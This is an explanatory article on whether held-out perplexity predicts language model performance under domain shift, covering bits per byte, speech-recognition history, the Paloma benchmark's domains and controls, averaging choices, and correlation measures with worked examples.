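# Held-out perplexity as a predictor of language model performance under domain shift

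## Perplexity, held-out text and what it is asked to predict

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model estimates which words or word fragments are likely to come next, and perplexity is low when it gave high probability to the ones that did. Researchers compute perplexity on held-out text, which is text they kept out of training, because a model can score well on its training text just by memorising it. Perplexity is easy to compute, needs no human-written answers and changes smoothly as a model improves. Developers therefore use it as a proxy for what they usually want to know but find hard or impossible to measure directly, such as whether the model will answer questions correctly or cope with kinds of text that were rare in its training data.

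### From token probabilities to bits per byte

A language model works on tokens, the pieces into which a program called a tokenizer cuts a text. Common words are often single tokens, while rarer words break into several. The vocabulary of possible tokens is fixed and typically runs to tens of thousands. At each position the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The evaluation uses only one of them, the probability of the token that comes next in the real text. For a text of T tokens, the cross-entropy loss L is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities:

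L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) is the probability of the i-th token given all the tokens before it, and the unit of L is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^L

If a text has three tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 3.00. The loss is their mean, 1.69 nats, and the perplexity is 5.4. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a perplexity of 50,000. The one badly predicted token accounts for more than half of the loss, and the calculation does not use the probabilities of tokens that did not occur.

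Perplexity per token is comparable between two models only if both tokenize the text in the same way. *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?* (Dudy and Bedrick, 2020) explains that a different tokenizer changes both the number of predictions and the number of options at each one, which makes the two models' tasks numerically incomparable. It gives the example of "velociraptor", which one model might have to predict in more pieces than another model with a larger vocabulary.

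The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text itself. If the text is B bytes long, then

bits per byte = (L / ln 2) × (T / B)

where dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits. The correction can reverse a ranking. Take a model with a loss of 2.0 nats whose tokens average 4.3 bytes, and another with a loss of 2.2 nats whose tokens average 5.0 bytes. Their perplexities are 7.39 and 9.03, and the first looks clearly better. But on 1,000 bytes of text the first model makes about 233 predictions, at a total cost of 465 nats (671 bits), and the second makes 200 predictions, at a total cost of 440 nats (635 bits). That is 0.67 bits per byte against 0.63, so the second model fits the text better. It has a harder choice at each step and fewer steps.

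Scoring by a unit of the text is an old idea. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) used a model that predicted each word from the previous two to estimate an upper bound of 1.75 bits per character for printed English. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), who introduced the Paloma benchmark in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, say that bits per byte only partially addresses the problem of comparing models with different vocabularies, and prefer to give all the models in a comparison the same vocabulary.

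### Three predictions under one name

"Performance under domain shift" covers several questions. A domain is a distinguishable kind of text, such as one subreddit, one academic field or one programming language. Domain shift is a difference between the distribution of the training text and that of the text or task used for evaluation. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) note in *Language Models* that "runs for a long time" is praise for a battery-operated toothbrush but much less clearly praise for a film, so a system that judges film reviews well may do badly on reviews of other products.

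The simplest case is one model scored on text unlike its training text. Texts differ in how predictable they are, so a higher loss on poetry than on computer code need not mean that the model learned less about poetry. The way the text was collected can matter even more. Magnusson and colleagues found that a single model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on an overlapping kind of text from another collection. They warn that such gaps can come from preprocessing rather than from how people in the field write.

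When several models with different pretraining corpora (the text each model first trains on) are evaluated on the same text, the comparison is cleaner because the text's difficulty is held constant. Differences in perplexity still reflect both how good each model is in general and how closely its corpus resembles the evaluation text. A model pretrained on many encyclopedia articles will tend to do well on Wikipedia, but its perplexity there doesn't show whether it would also beat the other models on legal contracts.

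The third use of perplexity is to predict performance on a downstream task, meaning a task other than predicting running text, such as question answering. The kind of measurement changes along with the text, because text loss is an average over every token in a document, while a task score depends on whether a particular answer is right. Recent evidence is mixed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted task results against bits per byte on held-out text, and runs from every data strategy and model size fell onto a single curve. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) studied language models for finance after compression, which shrinks a model to make it cheaper to run. Perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the compressed models correctly for classification tasks but incorrectly for answering numerical questions. Models compressed with GPTQ had better perplexity than those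 compressed with AWQ but did worse throughout the numerical tests. The two results are compatible. The models in the first comparison differed in size and in how they used their training data, so it is plausible that most abilities rose and fell together, whereas compression damaged some abilities and spared others.

Researchers often treat these cases as the same because they report the same metric for each. A low loss on held-out text from the training mixture supports a claim about that mixture. Extending the claim to new domains requires further evidence, and extending it to tasks requires a different kind of evidence.

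Developers rely on the extension in several practical decisions. During a training run, they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and may keep the one with the lowest held-out loss. They compare architectures by training each on the same data, and candidate corpora by training the same architecture on each. Someone who plans to fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller and more specific dataset, may choose the base model (the pretrained model before any fine-tuning) partly by its perplexity. Some of these decisions require stronger assumptions about the proxy than others. Checkpoints from one run share their data, tokenizer and design and differ only in how long they have trained, whereas base models from different developers may differ in all of these, and the outcome that matters comes only after more training.

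An alternative to perplexity is to measure task performance directly. Dudy and Bedrick welcome task-based evaluation but argue that it is not enough on its own: researchers pick different tasks, the tasks change from year to year, some popular datasets contain artifacts that undermine their scores, and many languages have no good task datasets. Running the tasks is also expensive when a developer has hundreds of small runs to compare.

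### What speech recognition found

Jelinek and colleagues introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure how hard a speech recognition task is. They used counterexamples to show that vocabulary size and branching factor (the number of words that can follow at a given point) are inadequate measures of difficulty. They argued that perplexity was a more appropriate measure of how many equivalent choices there are, although it had weaknesses of its own. Twenty years later, it was mainly used to judge models. In *Towards an Improved Performance Measure for Language Models*, Ueberla (1997) reports that researchers picked the model with lower perplexity and tuned model settings to minimise it, and he complains that many changes that greatly improved perplexity did little for recognition.

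A speech recogniser combines an acoustic model, which estimates how well the sound fits each possible word sequence, with a language model, which estimates how probable that sequence is, and outputs the sequence with the highest product. The language model is there to separate candidates that sound alike. The standard score is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

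Ueberla's toy example has a vocabulary of four words: are, bar, cookie and dinner. One language model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Someone says "bar", and the sound fits both "bar" and "are". The first model gives "bar" a higher probability than the second does, 0.3 against 0.2, so it has the lower perplexity on this word. But it gives "are" 0.4, so the recogniser is more likely to get the word wrong. The second model gives "bar" a higher probability than "are", and the recogniser gets it right.

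Iyer, Ostendorf and Meteer reported in 1997 that perplexity matched word error rate poorly. Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf tested the relationship in *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation* (1999), in what was effectively an experiment on domain shift. They had a small amount of text from the target domain, Japanese dialogues about sightseeing in Kyoto, and a larger amount of other dialogue. They built 47 language models by changing the weight of the two sources and the cut-off for rare words, then simulated recognition with each. The correlation between perplexity and word accuracy was −0.36, where −1 would be a perfect match. In a further experiment with eleven mixtures of telephone conversations and CNN news text, they reported a correlation of 0.59 and called it poor, without explaining its sign. Their own measure, based on the gap between the correct word and its strongest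 competitor, reached correlations of 0.82 and 0.81. However, they chose its two thresholds by searching for the highest correlation on the same data, and the best thresholds differed greatly between the two experiments.

Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, reported a result more favourable to perplexity at the same conference. Across 50 models of several types, trained on different amounts of text, perplexity correlated with word error rate at 0.955, and the best of their new measures barely improved on that correlation. They also built two models with identical perplexity, 134.4, but word error rates of 37.9 and 39.3 per cent. The probabilities that the two models gave to the words in the test text had almost identical distributions, so the difference had to lie in the probabilities of the words that did not occur, which is Ueberla's point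 measured on real speech.

The gap between 0.955 and −0.36 probably comes from the choice of models. In Ito's Kyoto experiment, the models differed mainly in their mixture of domains, and word accuracy ranged only from about 80 to 85 per cent. Clarkson and Robinson varied the amount of training data, which makes some models much better than others overall. Perplexity is good at separating strong models from weak ones, but it has been much less reliable for models of similar strength, which are the ones a developer choosing between corpora or settings usually has to compare.

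The disappointment was also partly due to the units. In *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001), Goodman argued, "with little evidence" by his own account, that error rates track entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, better than they track perplexity itself. Cutting perplexity from 100 to 90 is a 10 per cent reduction, but it lowers entropy only from 6.64 to 6.49 bits per word, or about 2 per cent, and Goodman thought errors should fall by roughly the same proportion as entropy.

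Results from modern systems agree with his on the size of the effect. Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of word error rate against the logarithm of perplexity. On a standard corpus of read English, the slope was 0.267 for models with perplexity below 50 and 0.092 above it, so cutting perplexity by 10 per cent removes about 3 per cent of the errors in the lower range and 1 per cent in the upper. On spontaneous Spanish speech the slopes were far smaller, at 0.046 and 0.014. One likely reason, they suggest, is that the Spanish language models had less to add, because their training text was only about 6 times the size of the transcripts the recogniser had already trained on, compared with about 80 times for English.

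They also showed that perplexity can change a lot while word error rate barely changes. Dividing a model's scores by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax flattens or sharpens its probabilities without changing how it ranks the candidate words at each position. When they varied the temperature and retuned the recogniser's settings each time, perplexity ranged from 34.1 to 135.1, but word error rate only from 3.71 to 3.87 per cent. When separately trained models differed in perplexity by that much, however, the model with lower perplexity did make fewer errors.

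### Scaling laws and the return of loss

Researchers kept using perplexity despite these findings because nothing equally convenient replaced it. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) released a shared corpus of almost a billion words for comparing models by perplexity. Their best combination of techniques cut the baseline's perplexity of 67.6 by 35 per cent, equivalent to a 10 per cent cut in cross-entropy. By the end of the 2010s researchers had shifted their attention towards downstream tasks. They presented BERT, an influential model of 2018, largely through its scores on question answering and similar tests.

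Scaling laws renewed interest in held-out loss. Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 showed that it falls along a smooth, predictable curve as model size, training text and computation increase. This let a laboratory train a series of small models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a model too expensive to train more than once. It could also work out how to divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more text. Task accuracy was poorly suited to this. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* notes that small and medium-sized models score close to chance on tests such as GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming problems). Their accuracy therefore gives almost nothing to fit a curve to, whereas loss improves measurably from the smallest model upwards.

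The regularity in those curves concerns loss on text much like the training text, but developers usually need to predict more than that. A developer might train the same architecture on two candidate corpora, keep the corpus with the lower loss on held-out web pages, and use the resulting model to build a medical question-answering system. Checking that choice requires separate loss figures for medical text and a way to score how often the easier measurement picks the same corpus as the more demanding one. The choice is sound only if the corpus that wins on web pages also wins on medical text, lower loss on medical text brings more correct answers to medical questions, and the model that answers more questions correctly straight after pretraining stays ahead once both models have been fine-tuned on medical examples.

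## Measuring perplexity across many kinds of text: the Paloma benchmark

Paloma (Perplexity Analysis for Language Model Assessment) measures a language model's loss separately on several hundred kinds of English text and computer code, using the same method for each. Magnusson and colleagues released it in December 2023 with 18 sources and 585 domains. They presented a revised version at NeurIPS 2024 with 16 of those sources and 546 domains. It contains about 124 million tokens, half for validation during development and half for the final test.

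### Sources and domains

Magnusson and colleagues distinguish a source from a domain. A source is a collection that reflects the decisions of the people who compiled it, such as a filtered scrape of the web. A domain is a set of documents written by people who share a social context, such as the members of one forum. Since nobody labels text by social context, the researchers use existing labels, such as website addresses, subreddit names and academic fields. These labels overlap, and academic papers appear in several sources, but the researchers count every domain as distinct.

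Researchers had already reported perplexity on seven of the 16 sources. These include C4 and Dolma, two large training corpora, and the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal text. Five more sources are finely divided and account for 515 of the 546 domains: 167 academic fields, 49 Wikipedia subject categories, 99 websites, 100 subreddits and 100 programming languages. TwitterAAE contains tweets that earlier researchers classified as African American or White-aligned English.

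The remaining three come from online communities known for hate speech: Gab, a politics board on 4chan, and nine "manosphere" forums. Low perplexity on these is not clearly good, because earlier work found that training on toxic text makes a model better at recognising toxicity but also more likely to produce it. Developers therefore have a reason to measure how familiar a model is with such text, whether they want the perplexity to be high or low.

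### Five controls

Two laboratories can get different perplexities from equally good models for reasons unrelated to either model. Magnusson and colleagues adopted five controls, two on training and three on evaluation, that each remove one source of these differences.

Evaluation text leaks into training data easily, because large corpora contain many copies of the same passages. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.70 nats on some domain, which is a perplexity of 14.9. If it has memorised 5 per cent of the tokens, so that its loss on them is close to zero, its average loss falls to about 2.57 and its perplexity to 13.0, which is enough to change the outcome of many comparisons between models. Keeping the evaluation documents out of the training data does not prevent leakage, because a web page in the training data may quote one of them at length.

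Magnusson and colleagues therefore use a Bloom filter to search for matching paragraphs, meaning stretches of text between line breaks. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. A program runs each evaluation paragraph through several hash functions, each of which turns the text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. It then runs every training paragraph through the same functions. If any of the positions still holds a 0, the paragraph is not in the evaluation data. If they all hold a 1, it almost certainly is. The work grows with the sum of the two collections' sizes, rather than with their product, as it would if the program compared every training text with every evaluation text. The filter came from the builders of the Dolma corpus, who had used it to find repetition within that corpus. According to *Dolma* (2024), it marked 19.1 per cent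 of the characters in their web text for removal.

Magnusson and colleagues don't count matches between paragraphs that have fewer than 13 words or symbols, or that contain only punctuation or emoji, because these recur by chance. When any other paragraph matches, they delete the whole training document. This removed only 0.002 per cent of documents from mC4-en, 0.010 per cent from C4, 0.062 per cent from Dolma, 0.099 per cent from RedPajama, 0.733 per cent from Falcon RefinedWeb and 2.753 per cent from The Pile, whose makers had deliberately repeated some of its contents. The method misses paragraphs that someone has lightly reworded. Magnusson and colleagues also exempt code, because lines of code are short and repeat constantly, so leakage could inflate the scores on the 100 programming languages.

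The order of the training data matters because a model tends to fit best the data it was trained on most recently. Two runs on the same corpus can differ just because one ended on more legal text. Most developers shuffle their documents at random, so Paloma asks them to use the same random order. Training code then joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into pieces of the maximum length the model can process at once, so two runs get the same pieces only if they also share a tokenizer and a piece length. Magnusson and colleagues let the number of pieces per training step vary, since laboratories with different hardware need different values.

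Perplexity also depends on which documents are in the evaluation sample. To measure this effect, Magnusson and colleagues drew 20 random samples of C4 at each of several sizes and scored them with checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters. The 20 results varied less when the samples were larger and when the model had trained for longer. Based on these results, they set a target of at least 1 million tokens per source and 100,000 per domain in each half of the benchmark. They take the same amount of text from nearly every domain within a source, because a domain that makes up a thousandth of a corpus would get only about 1,000 tokens in a random sample of a million. In setting these targets, they assumed that other kinds of text behave like C4, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Three sources, WikiText-103, the Penn Treebank and TwitterAAE, are included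 in full but still have fewer than a million tokens each.

Paloma asks developers to train with the vocabulary of GPT-NeoX-20B, which has about 50,000 entries. Models that already have another vocabulary are compared in bits per byte. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) shows how perplexity can mislead when vocabularies differ. It compared one model trained on four languages of southern India with separate models for each language. On Telugu, the multilingual model had better perplexity (39.70 against 42.34) but worse bits per byte (0.409 against 0.373). Those figures imply that its tokens averaged about 13.0 bytes and the single-language model's about 14.5, so it made more predictions, each easier on average. The multilingual model had better perplexity on two of the four languages, but the single-language models had better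 bits per byte on all four.

Bits per byte has a small bias because it scores only the tokenizer's way of splitting a text. A model may also give some probability to writing "raining" as "ra", "in" and "ing" instead of "rain" and "ing". The score leaves that probability out, although the text is identical, so the model looks slightly worse than it is. Magnusson and colleagues cite measurements in which the effect is typically below 0.5 per cent.

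The last control is to score each document separately. Many training programs instead compute validation loss on several documents packed into one input, because the training data already has that form. A model scored this way can use vocabulary and style from one document to predict the next, which lowers its loss without making it better at predicting a document on its own. Paloma splits documents that exceed the model's input length into pieces that do not overlap. The first tokens of each later piece then lack their true context, which raises the loss a little. Overlapping pieces would avoid this, but the model would have to process some of the text twice.

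### What earlier benchmarks left open

Paloma takes its input format and its bits per byte metric from The Pile, which Gao and colleagues released in 2020 as both a training corpus and a benchmark. Its academic fields and Wikipedia categories come from M2D2, which Reid and colleagues published in 2022. HELM, a broad evaluation that Liang and colleagues published the same year, mostly scores models on tasks but includes text from 14 domains. Liang and colleagues could access some models only through commercial interfaces, and they could not always see how those interfaces handled the input.

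| | The Pile | M2D2 | HELM | Paloma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 22 | 216 | 14 | 546 |
| Removal of leaked text | whole documents, in 2 domains | none | not required | any document with a matching paragraph, except for code |
| Training order | free | free | free | fixed |
| Sampling | uniform | uniform, with a minimum size | inherited from the original datasets | equal amounts per domain |
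| Vocabulary | free | free | free | fixed, or bits per byte |
| Input format | one document at a time | free | depends on the interface | one document at a time |

Anyone can score a finished model on Paloma's text, but the benchmark's training controls, which remove leaked documents and fix the training order, require a new training run. *OLMo* (2024), the report on an open model of 7 billion parameters, describes a developer who applied the first control by removing Paloma's text from the data before training. The model's fit was competitive with that of six others of similar size.

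### Six models that differ only in their corpus

Magnusson and colleagues applied the controls by training six models of 1 billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens each, with the same tokenizer and training procedure but a different corpus for each model. C4, mC4-en and Falcon RefinedWeb contain only pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, filtered in different ways. Dolma, RedPajama and The Pile add curated sources such as academic papers, code and encyclopedia articles.

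The models trained on Common Crawl alone had extreme gaps in perplexity between collections. The C4 model had a perplexity of 14 on Dolma's academic papers and 391,171 on RedPajama's arXiv papers. Guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary would have given about 50,000, so the C4 model must have been confidently predicting the wrong continuations.

The cause was probably a cleaning rule. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced C4, describes deleting every page that contained a curly bracket, to remove stray computer code. RedPajama keeps arXiv papers in LaTeX, the typesetting language they were written in. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) describes the preparation, which strips out the bibliography, the comments and everything before the first section but leaves the raw commands. LaTeX commands are full of curly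 brackets, which should never have appeared in the training data of a model trained only on C4. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) lists further rules that dropped lines without closing punctuation, lines of fewer than three words, and documents containing any word on a list of obscenities.

Magnusson and colleagues don't trace the failure to a particular rule, but their explanation is similar. They suggest that the Common Crawl models either were trained on too little text that isn't ordinary prose, or suffered from having a single set of filters applied to a single source. The models did not all fail on the same text. In the 2023 version, the models trained on mC4-en and Falcon RefinedWeb had perplexities above 10,000 on chat logs from an Ubuntu support channel, which contain shell commands and usernames in angle brackets, while the C4 model did not fail there. A corpus with several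 sources is safer because text that one source's filters remove can still come from another source.

The size of such a gap is a poor guide to the subject matter of the text. The same C4 model had a perplexity of 8,056 on the arXiv papers in The Pile, about 1/49 of its perplexity on the arXiv papers in RedPajama, and the makers of the two corpora processed the papers differently. Preprocessing also affects comparisons among web corpora. *OLMo* reports that a model tends to do well on Common Crawl text filtered the same way as its training data. For example, Falcon-7B had the best fit to Falcon RefinedWeb.

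A one-character difference between training and test texts can distort the loss on a domain. Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs along with its mistakes, tracked a large part of Paloma while training a model of 8 billion parameters. When the team lengthened the phases in which it lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step), the loss fell on web pages, Wikipedia and academic papers but rose markedly on subreddits, tweets, the manosphere forums and 4chan. Texts in some Paloma domains end with a space, which the training texts did not, and the longer phases had led the model to assign that ending an even lower probability. The rise therefore did not reflect a loss of competence on social media.

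Despite those warnings, the results for the corpora with curated sources are useful to developers. In the 2023 version, the gaps in perplexity between the models trained on Dolma, The Pile and RedPajama stayed almost constant throughout training. Magnusson and colleagues infer that a short run on part of such a corpus may predict how well a much longer run will fit a given source. The RedPajama model broke this pattern at its last checkpoint, just after a jump in its training loss.

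Between roughly 20 billion and 150 billion tokens of training, the C4 model got worse on 65 of the 585 domains in the 2023 version, and the mC4-en model got worse on 43. The other four models had only six such cases in total. Falcon RefinedWeb also comes entirely from Common Crawl, but its model mostly kept improving, perhaps because its filters kept text that the others removed. Increasing model size helped more consistently than training longer. Across Pythia models from 160 million to 7 billion parameters, every domain improved at each step up in size, though the most improved domain typically improved about twice as fast as the least improved one. Each corpus had only one training run, so small differences in perplexity between two of the six models could be noise, but differences of several thousand are too large to be.

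### How the average is taken

With 546 results for each model, most readers will want a summary, and the method of averaging can decide which model looks better. Magnusson and colleagues use two. Ordinary perplexity pools the tokens of all the domains in one calculation. The macro average takes the perplexity of each domain first and then averages the results:

macro average = (1/D) × Σ perplexity(d), summed over the D domains

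A model might have a perplexity of 14 on 99 domains and 391,171 on one more, all of equal size. Its loss is 2.64 nats on each of the 99 and 12.88 on the other. The mean is 2.74 nats, so the ordinary perplexity is about 15.5. The macro average is (99 × 14 + 391,171) ÷ 100, or about 3,926. The complete failure on one domain raises the ordinary perplexity only slightly, but it makes the macro average so large that changes in the other domains barely affect it. If the model's perplexity doubled on each of the 99 domains, its ordinary perplexity would rise to about 31, while its macro average would rise only from 3,926 to 3,939.

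Since the domains are the same size, the two calculations weight them identically and differ only in whether the averaging happens before or after the exponential. This choice can reverse a ranking even without a failure as extreme as the C4 model's. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) compares versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differ in how information passes between their layers. The version labelled AttnRes had perplexities of 518.6 on 4chan, 37.2 on the 99 websites and 43.8 on C4, while the paper's own design had 536.5, 36.0 and 42.3. Averaging the three perplexities directly puts AttnRes ahead, at about 200 against 205. Averaging the losses before taking the exponential puts the new design ahead, at 93.5 against 94.5. The paper states that it pools all the tokens from the 16 sources.

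Weights matter as well. A researcher can count every token equally, every domain equally or every source equally. Paloma's token counts imply these shares for four of its sources:

| Source | Equal tokens | Equal domains | Equal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers in 167 fields | 27% | 31% | 6.25% |
| 100 programming languages | 16% | 18% | 6.25% |
| C4 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 6.25% |
| Penn Treebank | 0.16% | 0.2% | 6.25% |

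The first two columns favour corpora that include academic papers and code, which is part of the reason the Common Crawl models do badly in Paloma's totals. Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that web text makes up a much smaller share of Paloma than of most training corpora. Weighting the sources equally corrects this but gives the Wall Street Journal articles as much influence as all 167 academic fields together. None of these mixtures is right for every use, so a developer with a particular use in mind should weight the domains by how closely they resemble it.

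Averaging within a domain also hides differences between types, which are the entries in a model's vocabulary. When Magnusson and colleagues broke down the loss of the 7-billion-parameter Pythia model on the 99 websites, 5 per cent of the types accounted for about half of the total. The model predicts these common words and word pieces fairly well, but they occur so often that their small losses add up to more than the large losses on rare words.

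A model can therefore have a lower perplexity than another and still predict many rare types worse. The 7-billion-parameter Pythia had a lower perplexity than the 1-billion-parameter Pythia on every domain. Yet the smaller model was better, on average, at predicting 8.5 per cent of the types on the 99 websites and 32.1 per cent of the types in TwitterAAE. Most of these types were rare, so a few occurrences could change their averages considerably, but some were not. For example, the smaller model was better at predicting the pronoun "I", which occurs 14,703 times in the 2023 version's collection of English from around the world. Medical terms and legal names are mostly rare types, so a model could get worse at predicting them with little effect on its perplexity.

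### Later use and successors

Researchers still used Paloma in 2025 and 2026, but often in different ways. *Investigating ReLoRA* (2025) scored its models on a small sample because the full set of 123.7 million tokens was too large. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used only the seven standard sources. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) used the same seven to check whether fine-tuning had damaged its models, but scored them with 2,048-token windows that overlapped by half, which Paloma's format does not allow. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) weighted all 16 sources equally in bits per byte.

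These choices are reasonable within a single paper, where every model goes through the same procedure. But the resulting numbers are not comparable across papers, which the controls were meant to make possible. Before comparing Paloma scores from two papers, a reader has to check that both used the same sources, weights, unit and input format.

Some researchers use only the Paloma domains they need. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) studied how models overfit when they see the same data repeatedly. For some experiments it matched the evaluation text to the training text, so that a model trained on Wikipedia, for example, was scored on held-out Wikipedia text from Dolma. This removes domain shift from the measurement, which suits a study of memorisation but would not show how the same model performs on legal contracts. Developers also use smaller collections during training. *Byte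 Language Models* (2026) describes the validation set for OLMo 3, a later model in the OLMo series, as 18,523 documents from C4, Dolma, WikiText-103 and several other collections that also supplied text to Paloma.

Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* documents a tool that compares two models on texts the user chooses, rather than on a fixed list of domains. The tool runs both models on the same documents, each with its own tokenizer, assigns the losses to individual bytes, and reports the gap in bits per byte for each slice of text. By default it reads at most 256 documents of up to 32 kilobytes per slice. It can also score only the answer to a question, with the question as context. Paloma's texts can be removed from the training data before training, but a user who picks texts after training cannot remove them. Marin warns that surprising results on code and web text may therefore reflect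 examples the model has already seen.

Paloma itself has the same problem, which grows with time. Its text has been public since 2023, so any new web corpus may contain it unless the corpus's builders filter it out.

### Languages and tasks outside its reach

Paloma covers only English and code. Extending it to other languages would require more than adding domains, because bits per byte can compare two models on the same text but can't fairly compare one model across languages. Scripts differ in how many bytes they need: Latin letters take one byte each, and Khmer characters typically take three. If a model's total loss on a sentence is 100 bits in both languages, and the sentence takes up 100 bytes in English and 300 in Khmer, the model scores 1.0 bits per byte on the English and 0.33 on the Khmer, even though it predicted both versions equally well.

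*Apples to Apples?* (2026) measured the size of this effect by training 50 small models, covering ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, each on one language's part of a parallel corpus. The rank correlation between a language's bits per byte and the number of bytes its text takes up was −0.94, so models seemed better for languages whose text takes up more bytes. Perplexity had a similar correlation, −0.93, with the number of tokens. The total loss on a sentence, not divided by length, had no significant correlation with bytes, characters or tokens. Totals are only comparable if the sentences mean the same thing in every language, so this method requires translations.

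Multilingual evaluations therefore tend to use parallel text. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses FLORES+, a set of the same sentences translated into many languages. It averages bits per byte over 31 languages, weighting each language equally, as Paloma's macro average does for domains, and adds bits per sentence for comparisons between languages. This approach loses the variety within each language, because subreddits and chat logs aren't translated into 31 languages. The results can show that a model is weak in Tamil, but not whether it is weak on Tamil news or Tamil forum posts.

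Paloma does not measure how well a model performs tasks either. Magnusson and colleagues noted in 2023 that earlier studies disagreed about whether perplexity predicts task performance, and they hoped their controlled measurements would help to settle the question. Marin's experience suggests why the answer may depend on the data. Late in training, the team replaced about 30 per cent of the training mixture with sources that developers consider high quality, such as Wikipedia and arXiv papers. The loss fell consistently on the matching parts of Paloma, but task performance got worse. The team's explanation is that the new sources displaced some of the multiple-choice questions and similar material that are more common in ordinary web pages and help a model work out what a task requires.

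## How a proxy is scored: correlation measures and what they can hide

To test a proxy, researchers take a set of models, measure both the proxy and the harder-to-measure result it stands in for, and compute how well the two agree. Several statistics can measure this agreement, and they can give very different impressions of the same data.

### The measures, worked by hand

Suppose five models have the following perplexities on held-out text and accuracies on a question-answering test. Rank 1 goes to the lowest perplexity and the highest accuracy.

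| Model | Perplexity | Perplexity rank | Accuracy | Accuracy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 60% | 2 |
| B | 13 | 2 | 62% | 1 |
| C | 14 | 3 | 58% | 3 |
| D | 15 | 4 | 54% | 5 |
| E | 16 | 5 | 55% | 4 |

Pearson's r measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. With x for perplexity, y for accuracy and bars for the means,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

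Here the numerator is −18 and the denominator is √(10 × 44.8), or 21.2, so r is −0.85. The sign is negative because accuracy falls as perplexity rises. R-squared (R²) is the share of the variance in accuracy that a fitted line or curve accounts for. For a straight line fitted to the same points, it equals r², which is 0.72 here.

Spearman's rho uses only the ranks. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties

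rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The differences are −1, 1, 0, −1 and 1. Their squares add up to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

Kendall's tau compares the models two at a time. Five models make ten pairs, and perplexity puts all but two of them, A with B and D with E, in the right order. Tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Decision accuracy, which *DataDecide* (2025) used for choosing between training corpora, is the share in the right order, here 80 per cent.

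The last two measures contain the same information, as Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, show. If C of N pairs agree and there are no ties, the other N − C disagree, so

tau = (C − (N − C)) / N = 2 × (C/N) − 1

and decision accuracy, C/N, equals (tau + 1)/2. A proxy that guesses at random has a tau of about 0 and a decision accuracy of about 50 per cent, so a decision accuracy of 60 per cent is a weak result. Ties break the equality. If two of the models had the same accuracy, and perplexity ordered eight of the other nine pairs correctly, tau would be 0.7 by the same formula but decision accuracy would still be 80 per cent, not 85.

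Rho penalises large displacements more than tau does because it squares them. If the accuracy ranks were 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, perplexity would again misorder two pairs, so tau would stay at 0.6, but rho would fall to 0.7 because the model ranked first by perplexity would be third in accuracy.

A developer choosing one model also wants to know how much performance a wrong choice would lose. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calls this loss regret and defines it as the best candidate's result minus the result of the candidate the proxy ranks first. Model A has the lowest perplexity but model B performs best, so the regret is the gap between their results, 2 percentage points.

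If D and E were much weaker, with perplexities of 40 and 41 and accuracies of 20 and 21 per cent, none of the ranks would change.

| Measure | What it measures | Original models | D and E much weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | closeness to a straight line | −0.85 | −0.998 |
| R² | share of variance accounted for | 0.72 | 0.995 |
| Spearman's rho | agreement between rankings | 0.8 | 0.8 |
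| Kendall's tau | pairs ordered alike minus pairs ordered differently | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Decision accuracy | share of pairs in the right order | 80% | 80% |
| Regret | accuracy lost by taking the proxy's favourite | 2 points | 2 points |

Pearson's r is now almost perfect, yet perplexity still puts the same two pairs in the wrong order and a developer still picks the wrong model. Viola calculates the largest regret possible at a given correlation. With five candidates, r must reach about 0.9995 to rule out losing more than 5 points on a 100-point scale, and an r of 0.7 rules out no loss, however large. These are worst cases over every possible set of scores, including many that no real proxy would produce, so they don't show how much a developer should expect to lose.

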